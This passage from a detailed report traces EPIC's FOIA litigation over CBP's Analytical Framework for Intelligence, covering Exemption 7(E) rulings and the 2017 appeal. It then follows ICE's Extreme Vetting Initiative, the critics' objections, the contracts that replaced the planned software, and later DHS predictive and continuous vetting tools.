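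EPIC (2016) announced that it had "prevailed" and quoted Walton's remark that it had "the more convincing argument". It also said, misleadingly, that he had found that CBP failed to disclose information about AFI. Walton had found that CBP had not justified withholding the disputed material, and he did not order the agency to release any of it. He denied CBP's motion for judgment, granted EPIC's only in part, and told CBP to produce a more detailed Vaughn index, the list in which an agency justifies what it withholds. He wrote that CBP "may yet prevail" if it did so.

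Khaliah Barnes, EPIC's lead lawyer in the case, told Courthouse News that the ruling was a step toward public understanding of AFI. She said it also confirmed that CBP had the burden of proof and could not meet it by simply reciting the wording of the law.

The new index described six training modules and their exercises, and confirmed that AFI's contracts involved products from LexisNexis, a company that sells access to legal and personal records. But it does not seem to have led CBP to release any more pages in full. In 2017 CBP was still withholding material on 269 pages, the same number it had redacted or withheld in February 2015, though it may have removed some redactions within those pages. (CBP's brief of May 2016 mentions 314 pages, without explaining the difference.)

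### Whether screening is an investigation

On March 24, 2017, Walton ruled for CBP on everything still in dispute: screenshots, training materials, contracts and documents about data sources (Walton, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2017). EPIC appealed in April (EPIC, 2017).

EPIC's main argument concerned the wording of Exemption 7(E), which protects techniques, procedures and guidelines "for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions". EPIC accepted that CBP had compiled the AFI records for law enforcement purposes, but argued that an investigation takes place only during or after a crime. On this reading, the exemption does not cover a system that looks for risks among people whom no one suspects, because that is crime prevention. EPIC took its definition of an investigation from a 2013 ruling in another of its suits against DHS. The appeals court had since reversed that ruling on other grounds.

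Walton replied that nothing in FOIA limits the exemption to criminal investigations. He noted that Congress had used the word "criminal" in the neighboring Exemption 7(D), so it knew how to impose that limit. This is a good argument that the exemption covers civil investigations, but EPIC had argued that routine screening is not an investigation at all.

The D.C. Circuit upheld Walton's decision on August 1, 2017, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Customs and Border Protection*. The judges agreed that the exemption covers more than criminal investigations, but they cited two precedents that were more relevant to EPIC's argument. In 2016 the court had let the Defense Department withhold records about polygraph examinations, partly because the government uses them to screen applicants for security clearances. In 2014 it had protected emergency plans for dam failures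 from disclosure. The polygraph case is more similar to AFI because most applicants for a clearance, like most travelers, are not suspected of anything.

CBP's *Appellee's Reply in Support of Motion for Summary Affirmance* (2017) had argued for an even broader rule, that FOIA "does not require the technique to be investigatory". That is hard to reconcile with the word "investigations" in the exemption, and the court did not repeat it. The reply also quoted an earlier decision saying that steps to prevent terrorism serve "law enforcement purposes", but EPIC had already conceded to Walton that AFI's records had such a purpose.

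The court decided the appeal by summary affirmance, a procedure for cases the judges consider too clear to need full briefing and oral argument. It did not publish the order, which suggests that it saw no new law in the case. This was a worse defeat for EPIC than the March ruling, because the appeals court considered it already settled whether screening counts as an investigation.

### How much risk an agency must show

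EPIC also argued that CBP had not shown a real risk that people would use the records to evade the law. CBP replied that techniques and procedures receive protection without proof of any risk. Walton examined the risk anyway and found that CBP had shown enough.

He described the requirement as "a relatively low bar". Under *Blackwell v. FBI* (2011), an agency need only "demonstrate logically how the release of the requested information might create a risk" of people getting around the law. The standard is lower still under *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), where even the chance of a reasonably expected risk is enough. An agency therefore does not have to identify anyone who has used similar information to escape detection, or estimate how likely this is.

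CBP gave two main reasons why releasing the training papers would be dangerous. The first was that they could help an intruder enter AFI and alter or delete data. This is not very persuasive for something like a card of keyboard shortcuts, which would be of little use to anyone who could not already log in, but it is more persuasive for encryption details and instructions on how CBP approves new users. The second reason, which is easier to believe, was that criminals could learn what officers search for and change their behavior. For example, a smuggler who knew which databases AFI searched could work out which ones it did not and plan accordingly.

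Walton accepted both accounts. He based his decision on CBP's index and sworn declarations, and the filings he listed as considered do not include the withheld pages. EPIC thought the claimed risks were implausible, but it could not see the pages, so it had little evidence to contradict CBP.

The final dispute was over whether CBP had released everything it could separate from the secret material. Walton acknowledged that CBP's declaration "merely recites" the legal standard, but found it sufficient when read together with the new index. On appeal, EPIC called this inconsistent with his first ruling. CBP's lawyers answered that a judge can reach different conclusions from different evidence, and the appeals court found no error.

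### Obtaining the rules of a screening system

The February 2016 ruling stopped CBP from withholding hundreds of pages on the basis of a general statement about law enforcement, which makes it useful to anyone who requests records about a government screening system. A requester who sues can insist on knowing what documents exist and why the agency is withholding them. In this case, that information alone revealed the outline of the training course and the name of a data supplier.

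The rules themselves are much harder to get. The more precisely a document explains why a system flags someone, the more it would help people avoid being flagged, so the agency can more easily meet the court's test. Exemption 7(E) also does not require judges to weigh that risk against the public's interest in knowing whether the rules are fair or accurate. The precedents behind the AFI decision bind federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., but courts elsewhere can read the exemption more narrowly.

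FOIA is also poorly suited to the problem Tran raised, of a traveler who wants to know whether an assessment contains an error. A document released under FOIA is in effect open to everyone, including smugglers, so a court cannot use FOIA to show travelers their own files in confidence. The Privacy Act was designed for that purpose, but the Department of Homeland Security exempted AFI from parts of it in August 2012.

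Requests for evidence of how well a system works can meet the same obstacle as requests for its rules, even though an error rate is of little use to a smuggler. FedScoop asked CBP for the model cards of two AI tools for border security, one of which looks for anomalies in passports. Model cards are short documents that are supposed to explain how an AI system works and how well it performs. CBP released them with heavy redactions, saying they were too sensitive to publish in full. Some experts on government told FedScoop that this position could be overly broad.

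## The Extreme Vetting Initiative and later screening, 2017–2026

In July 2017, about two weeks before EPIC lost its appeal over AFI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) invited technology companies to Arlington, Virginia, to seek ideas for software that would assess foreign visitors before they arrived and keep assessing them until they left. ICE, the DHS agency that enforces immigration law inside the country, called the plan the Extreme Vetting Initiative, echoing a campaign promise by Donald Trump.

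### What ICE proposed

The proposal came from the ICE unit that looks for people who overstay or otherwise violate their visas. In a requirements paper, ICE wrote that the unit reviewed more than a million leads a year and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017), which brought the plan to public attention, quoted ICE's complaint that its vetting was "time-consuming and manually labor-intensive". So many companies wanted to attend ICE's event for interested companies that the agency added a second day.

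ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Presentation* (2017) described PATRIOT, a tool that already automated some of the work. PATRIOT takes visa applications from the State Department and checks them against DHS records in ATS. It shows a red light if DHS holds potentially damaging information about the applicant and a green light if not. According to Sharma's *The National Vetting Enterprise* (2019), an ICE officer reviews each result before it goes to the consular officer who decides on the visa.

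ICE now wanted one system to cover a visitor's whole stay, with "regular, periodic and/or continuous review" for changes in the visitor's "risk profile". Besides government databases, the contractor would search news media, blogs, academic websites and social media such as Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. It would use only free, public sources, through computers that outsiders could not trace to ICE.

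The most disputed part of the initiative was what ICE hoped to predict. In its Statement of Objectives, quoted in the *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative* (2017), ICE sought a way to evaluate an applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and ability to contribute to national interests, and to assess whether the applicant intended to commit crimes or terrorism. This wording came from Trump's first travel ban, issued in January 2017. The order that replaced the ban in March dropped the "positively contributing" test, but ICE kept it in its June statement.

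### What existed and what did not

ICE had not built the predictive system and did not know whether anyone could. In its *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017), ICE repeatedly told companies that it was still in the planning phase. The next day's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017) added that probably no single company or product met all of ICE's needs. Carissa Cutrell, an ICE spokeswoman, later said that DHS had not begun building the program and that the request to companies was only "an opportunity to gather information".

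ICE was already monitoring social media before Trump's election. In August 2016, it launched a pilot to follow the online activity of visa holders from certain countries, from the time they applied until they left. Staff looked for threats to public safety and links to terrorist groups. If someone overstayed, ICE could also use the person's posts to find and detain them.

ICE set few limits on the data a new system might use. It told companies, "We are open to anything right now," but said its privacy staff would have to review new data sources. When one company warned that the ACLU had stopped a similar FBI project, ICE replied that it would continue "until someone says that we can't." It expected fewer obstacles because its targets were not citizens.

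ICE left open whether the system would also cover permanent residents, who have Privacy Act rights that people on temporary visas do not. Its Statement of Objectives described the lack of continuous vetting of permanent residents as a significant risk. But when General Dynamics asked whether the contract would include them, ICE put off answering.

### The officials' case for automation

In ProPublica's *Extreme Digital Vetting of Visitors to the U.S. Moves Forward* (November 2017), George Joseph reported on another industry conference. ICE had by then renamed the plan Visa Lifecycle Vetting. Louis Rodi, an official in ICE's investigative branch, argued that millions of people come and go every year, so the agency had to be "smart about it". He wanted a tool with "risk-based matrices" to predict which visa holders were dangerous. ICE would then continuously watch only that group's public posts.

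In July, ICE had made the related argument that private companies already search their data for outliers and possible causes of risk. Claude Arnold, a former ICE agent, told Joseph that social media is more valuable because countries such as Iraq and Syria give the United States little intelligence about their citizens.

The number of visitors is a good reason to automate searches of government records, as PATRIOT already did to some extent, but it is not evidence that social media posts can predict who is dangerous. Rodi acknowledged that social media alone had not yet turned up a reason to refuse anyone a visa, but said it might one day identify someone missing from government records.

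Earlier DHS tests of social media screening had also found little of use. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposed the initiative, described trials by US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that decides applications for immigration benefits. The agency screened about 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 other cases. Social media helped in only a small number, mainly by suggesting further questions to ask. Staff could not reliably match accounts to applicants, and even with the right account they struggled to tell whether its contents were true. In February 2017, the DHS inspector general found that the department had not measured whether its social media pilots worked.

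### The letters of November 16, 2017

On November 16, 2017, EPIC and 55 other organizations wrote to Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, urging her to abandon the plan. More than 50 technical experts sent a separate letter opposing it.

The coalition first objected that no American law defines a "positively contributing member of society". A developer would therefore have to substitute something measurable, such as income or whether the tone of a person's posts seemed threatening. The software might predict income well without measuring contribution at all. Sharma added that such a system learns from a person who confirms whether each of its red or green lights was right. With no agreed definition, that person's opinions would become the standard. The experts warned that ICE could then flag groups of immigrants arbitrarily "under a veneer of objectivity".

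Terrorism is easier to define, but software has very few cases to learn from. *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm* (Patel, 2017) cited a Cato Institute finding that over about 40 years the United States issued 7.38 million visas for each one it gave to a terrorist. At that rate, a system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would raise about 7,400 false alarms per terrorist, the same problem FAST had. Cathy O'Neil, a critic of predictive algorithms who signed the experts' letter, told Joseph that someone would have to "choose a ratio" between innocent people kept out and dangerous people let in.

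This objection is weaker for ordinary crime, which is more common than terrorism. It does not apply to overstays, because ICE can find them by comparing entry and exit records, without predicting anything.

The coalition also argued that software could not understand social media. Tools of the time had trouble judging whether a post was positive or negative, and most could not reliably analyze languages other than English. This objection has weakened more than the others, because current language models handle slang and foreign languages far better. But there is still no definition of a good contributor, and there are still too few past cases of terrorism to base predictions on. People misread posts too. In 2012 border agents turned away a British tourist who had joked on Twitter that he was going to "destroy America", meaning that he planned to party.

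The coalition called the plan "tailor-made for discrimination". It pointed to the wording ICE had taken from the travel ban, and to Trump's statement that his proposed ban on Muslim immigration had "morphed into" extreme vetting. The algorithm did not exist, so nobody could test it for bias, and the charge rested on the plan's origins and vague criteria. The earlier pilots give the charge some support. According to the Brennan Center, at least two targeted Syrian refugees, and at least two used a tool tailored to Arabic speakers.

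Finally, the coalition predicted that visa applicants, and the people who write to them, would censor themselves online. General research on government surveillance supports this. In a survey that the Brennan Center cited, 62% of US internet users said they would be less likely to discuss certain topics if the government was watching. Actual behavior may change less. A study of 41 countries found that searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by about 4% after news of surveillance. Neither study examined visa applicants, who have more to lose.

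ICE required its contractor to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads a year and required each lead to be "accurate and thorough". The unit already sent out about 8,400 cases a year. The coalition took the minimum as proof that ICE cared about quantity rather than quality. That conclusion was too strong, though a fixed minimum could still encourage a contractor to pass on weak cases.

In its announcement of the letter, EPIC described the initiative as if it were already operating, with "secret profiles" used to "make final determinations" about visa applicants. ICE had no such system, and its requirements paper called for a recommendation to the State Department, which would still decide on the visa.

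### What ICE bought in 2018

ICE dropped machine learning from its plans in the first half of 2018. Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018) quoted the Washington Post's report of the change that May. An ICE official told the Post that no "out-of-the-box" software could deliver the quality of monitoring the agency wanted.

The critics claimed a victory. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018), Bennie Thompson, who had asked DHS in April to halt the plan, said ICE had "agreed with us", though ICE had not said so. As Sharma noted, DHS did not acknowledge the objections about rights and discrimination. Public pressure may have influenced the decision, but ICE's stated reason concerned only what companies could supply.

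That reason partly supports the experts, who had written that "no computational methods" could reliably assess the traits ICE wanted to measure. But ICE could revive the plan if it decided that software had improved. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center asked whether ICE had realized only that the technology did not exist yet, or that the whole idea was "a complete fantasy".

ICE hired contract staff instead. Washington Technology's *ManTech protests General Dynamics win of controversial DHS-ICE contract* (2018) reported that General Dynamics had won the $113 million contract. About 180 people would watch the public posts of 10,000 foreign visitors whom ICE had flagged as high-risk, and would stop watching any visitor who became a legal resident. ManTech, a rival contractor, challenged the award that August, but Sharma still named General Dynamics as the winner in January 2019.

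Thompson was therefore wrong to say that ICE had "canceled" the program. The contract no longer included software to judge a person's character, but ICE still had to choose which visitors to watch. DHS would identify them before the analysts began, and it still screened visa applicants mainly with PATRIOT, which used rules and ATS records.

### The requests for records on extreme vetting

On March 1, 2018, EPIC joined a FOIA request, led by the civil rights group Muslim Advocates, for records on the initiative. EPIC said the request sought ICE's policies and procedures, including how the agency collected and used social media information. Muslim Advocates' *Extreme Vetting Initiative FOIA* still lists the request as pending.

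EPIC does not appear to have sued over the Extreme Vetting Initiative itself, though its case page can suggest otherwise. There, EPIC listed social media profiling among several ICE practices and said it had filed "multiple FOIA lawsuits" about them. The ICE cases it described in more detail concerned tools for searching mobile phones and Palantir's software.

The Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, sued over the administration's wider "extreme vetting" policies in October 2017. The institute's *Ideological Screening at the Border* lists an ICE memo on expanding the agency's visa security program worldwide. In another document, published by the ACLU, ICE proposed extending PATRIOT to all 225 posts that issue temporary visas, at a time when its visa security program operated at 30. Within the agency, then, "extreme vetting" could also mean more of the existing rule-based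 screening. In April 2022 a federal appeals court reversed orders that would have required the government to disclose two sets of records in the Knight case.

### EPIC's suit over Palantir's systems at ICE

EPIC's own request in August 2017 concerned two systems that Palantir had built for ICE. FALCON lets agents search many datasets at once and see how people and records are connected. Investigative Case Management holds ICE's investigation files and links related cases. The request was somewhat relevant to extreme vetting because ICE had told companies that the new vetting system would need to search FALCON.

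EPIC sued on December 15, 2017. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Immigration & Customs Enforcement*, EPIC alleged that Palantir's products provided "the basis for deportation determinations" and that the company used secret techniques to judge whether people were fit for work or travel and whether they needed further investigation.

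Judge Randolph Moss ordered ICE to release at least 500 pages a month, starting that March, and ICE had finished by November 2018. EPIC then questioned some of ICE's redactions. It formally challenged them in July 2019, and ICE released the disputed documents the same day. The court dismissed the case on January 31, 2020, after a settlement in which EPIC received attorneys' fees. EPIC had more success against these redactions than against CBP's in the AFI case, but the case ended without a ruling that other requesters could use.

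When EPIC (2020) announced the settlement, it said the records revealed a program that could link phone numbers, GPS data and social network data. FALCON also held Social Security numbers, financial records, call records and records from internet providers.

The first batch of pages that ICE (2018) sent EPIC includes routine emails about the registration codes of different parts of Palantir. A more informative page, about a contract year that began in March 2014, includes ICE's complaint that its software licenses allowed FALCON to add either a modest number of users or a few small datasets, but not both. Managers had already chosen 16 more datasets to add.

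These records show that ICE wanted to combine more data about people and was running into the limits of its contract. They do not establish the complaint's larger claim about secret judgments of individuals. EPIC mentions no score or prediction in its summary of the records. On its case page, EPIC described one part of FALCON that looks for anomalies and another that generates leads, but these parts concern trade crimes and the trafficking of weapons and technology. An agent can still use FALCON's links to decide whom to investigate, and a wrong link could do as much harm as a wrong score.

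FALCON remained important to ICE. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet*, published in September 2025, described FALCON as a platform for searching dozens of government and commercial datasets. The article relied on records obtained by another group, Just Futures Law.

### Continuous vetting and newer predictive tools

The government went ahead with continuous vetting without the software ICE had wanted. In January 2018 Kirstjen Nielsen, the secretary of homeland security, told the Senate that immigrants would be "continuously vetted against intelligence and criminal databases". The next month Trump ordered the creation of a National Vetting Center, where immigration, law enforcement and intelligence agencies work together. Such checks can reveal a new arrest or watch-list entry without requiring a computer to predict what someone will do.

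ATS also receives social media account names through a State Department consular database. In April 2019 the department received approval to collect the names from visa applicants, a group the Brennan Center put at about 15 million people a year. EPIC had opposed the collection. Officers can use an account name to look up what an applicant has posted, but the name is not itself an assessment of those posts.

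ICE kept paying for help with visa vetting. In September 2024 it gave General Dynamics an order for "Visa Lifecycle Support Services", according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The order is worth up to $37.4 million and lasts four years and 10 months, which would take it into 2029. Its title and contractor suggest that the work grew out of the 2018 contract.

Elsewhere, DHS did adopt tools that make predictions about individuals. In December 2024 it published an inventory of almost 200 uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* reported that DHS had ended a program that looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications and another that predicted approvals of a common immigration form. DHS kept the "Hurricane Score", which ICE uses in decisions about detention. This score is closer to the personal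 risk score that EPIC had warned about than ATS's traveler assessments are, but it applies to people already in immigration proceedings rather than to travelers in general.

In January 2025, Trump signed an order that restored the vetting standards of his first term and demanded stricter oversight of foreigners already in the country, according to *6 March 2017 Presidential Memorandum*, a page by NAFSA, an association of international educators. The American Immigration Lawyers Association criticized the administration's renewed "extreme vetting" in *A Better Way on Immigration*, arguing that treating every immigrant as a potential criminal takes staff away from finding real threats. Officials at US Citizenship and Immigration Services had raised a similar concern in 2016, warning the incoming administration that mass social media screening diverted staff from the targeted checks they were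 trained to do.
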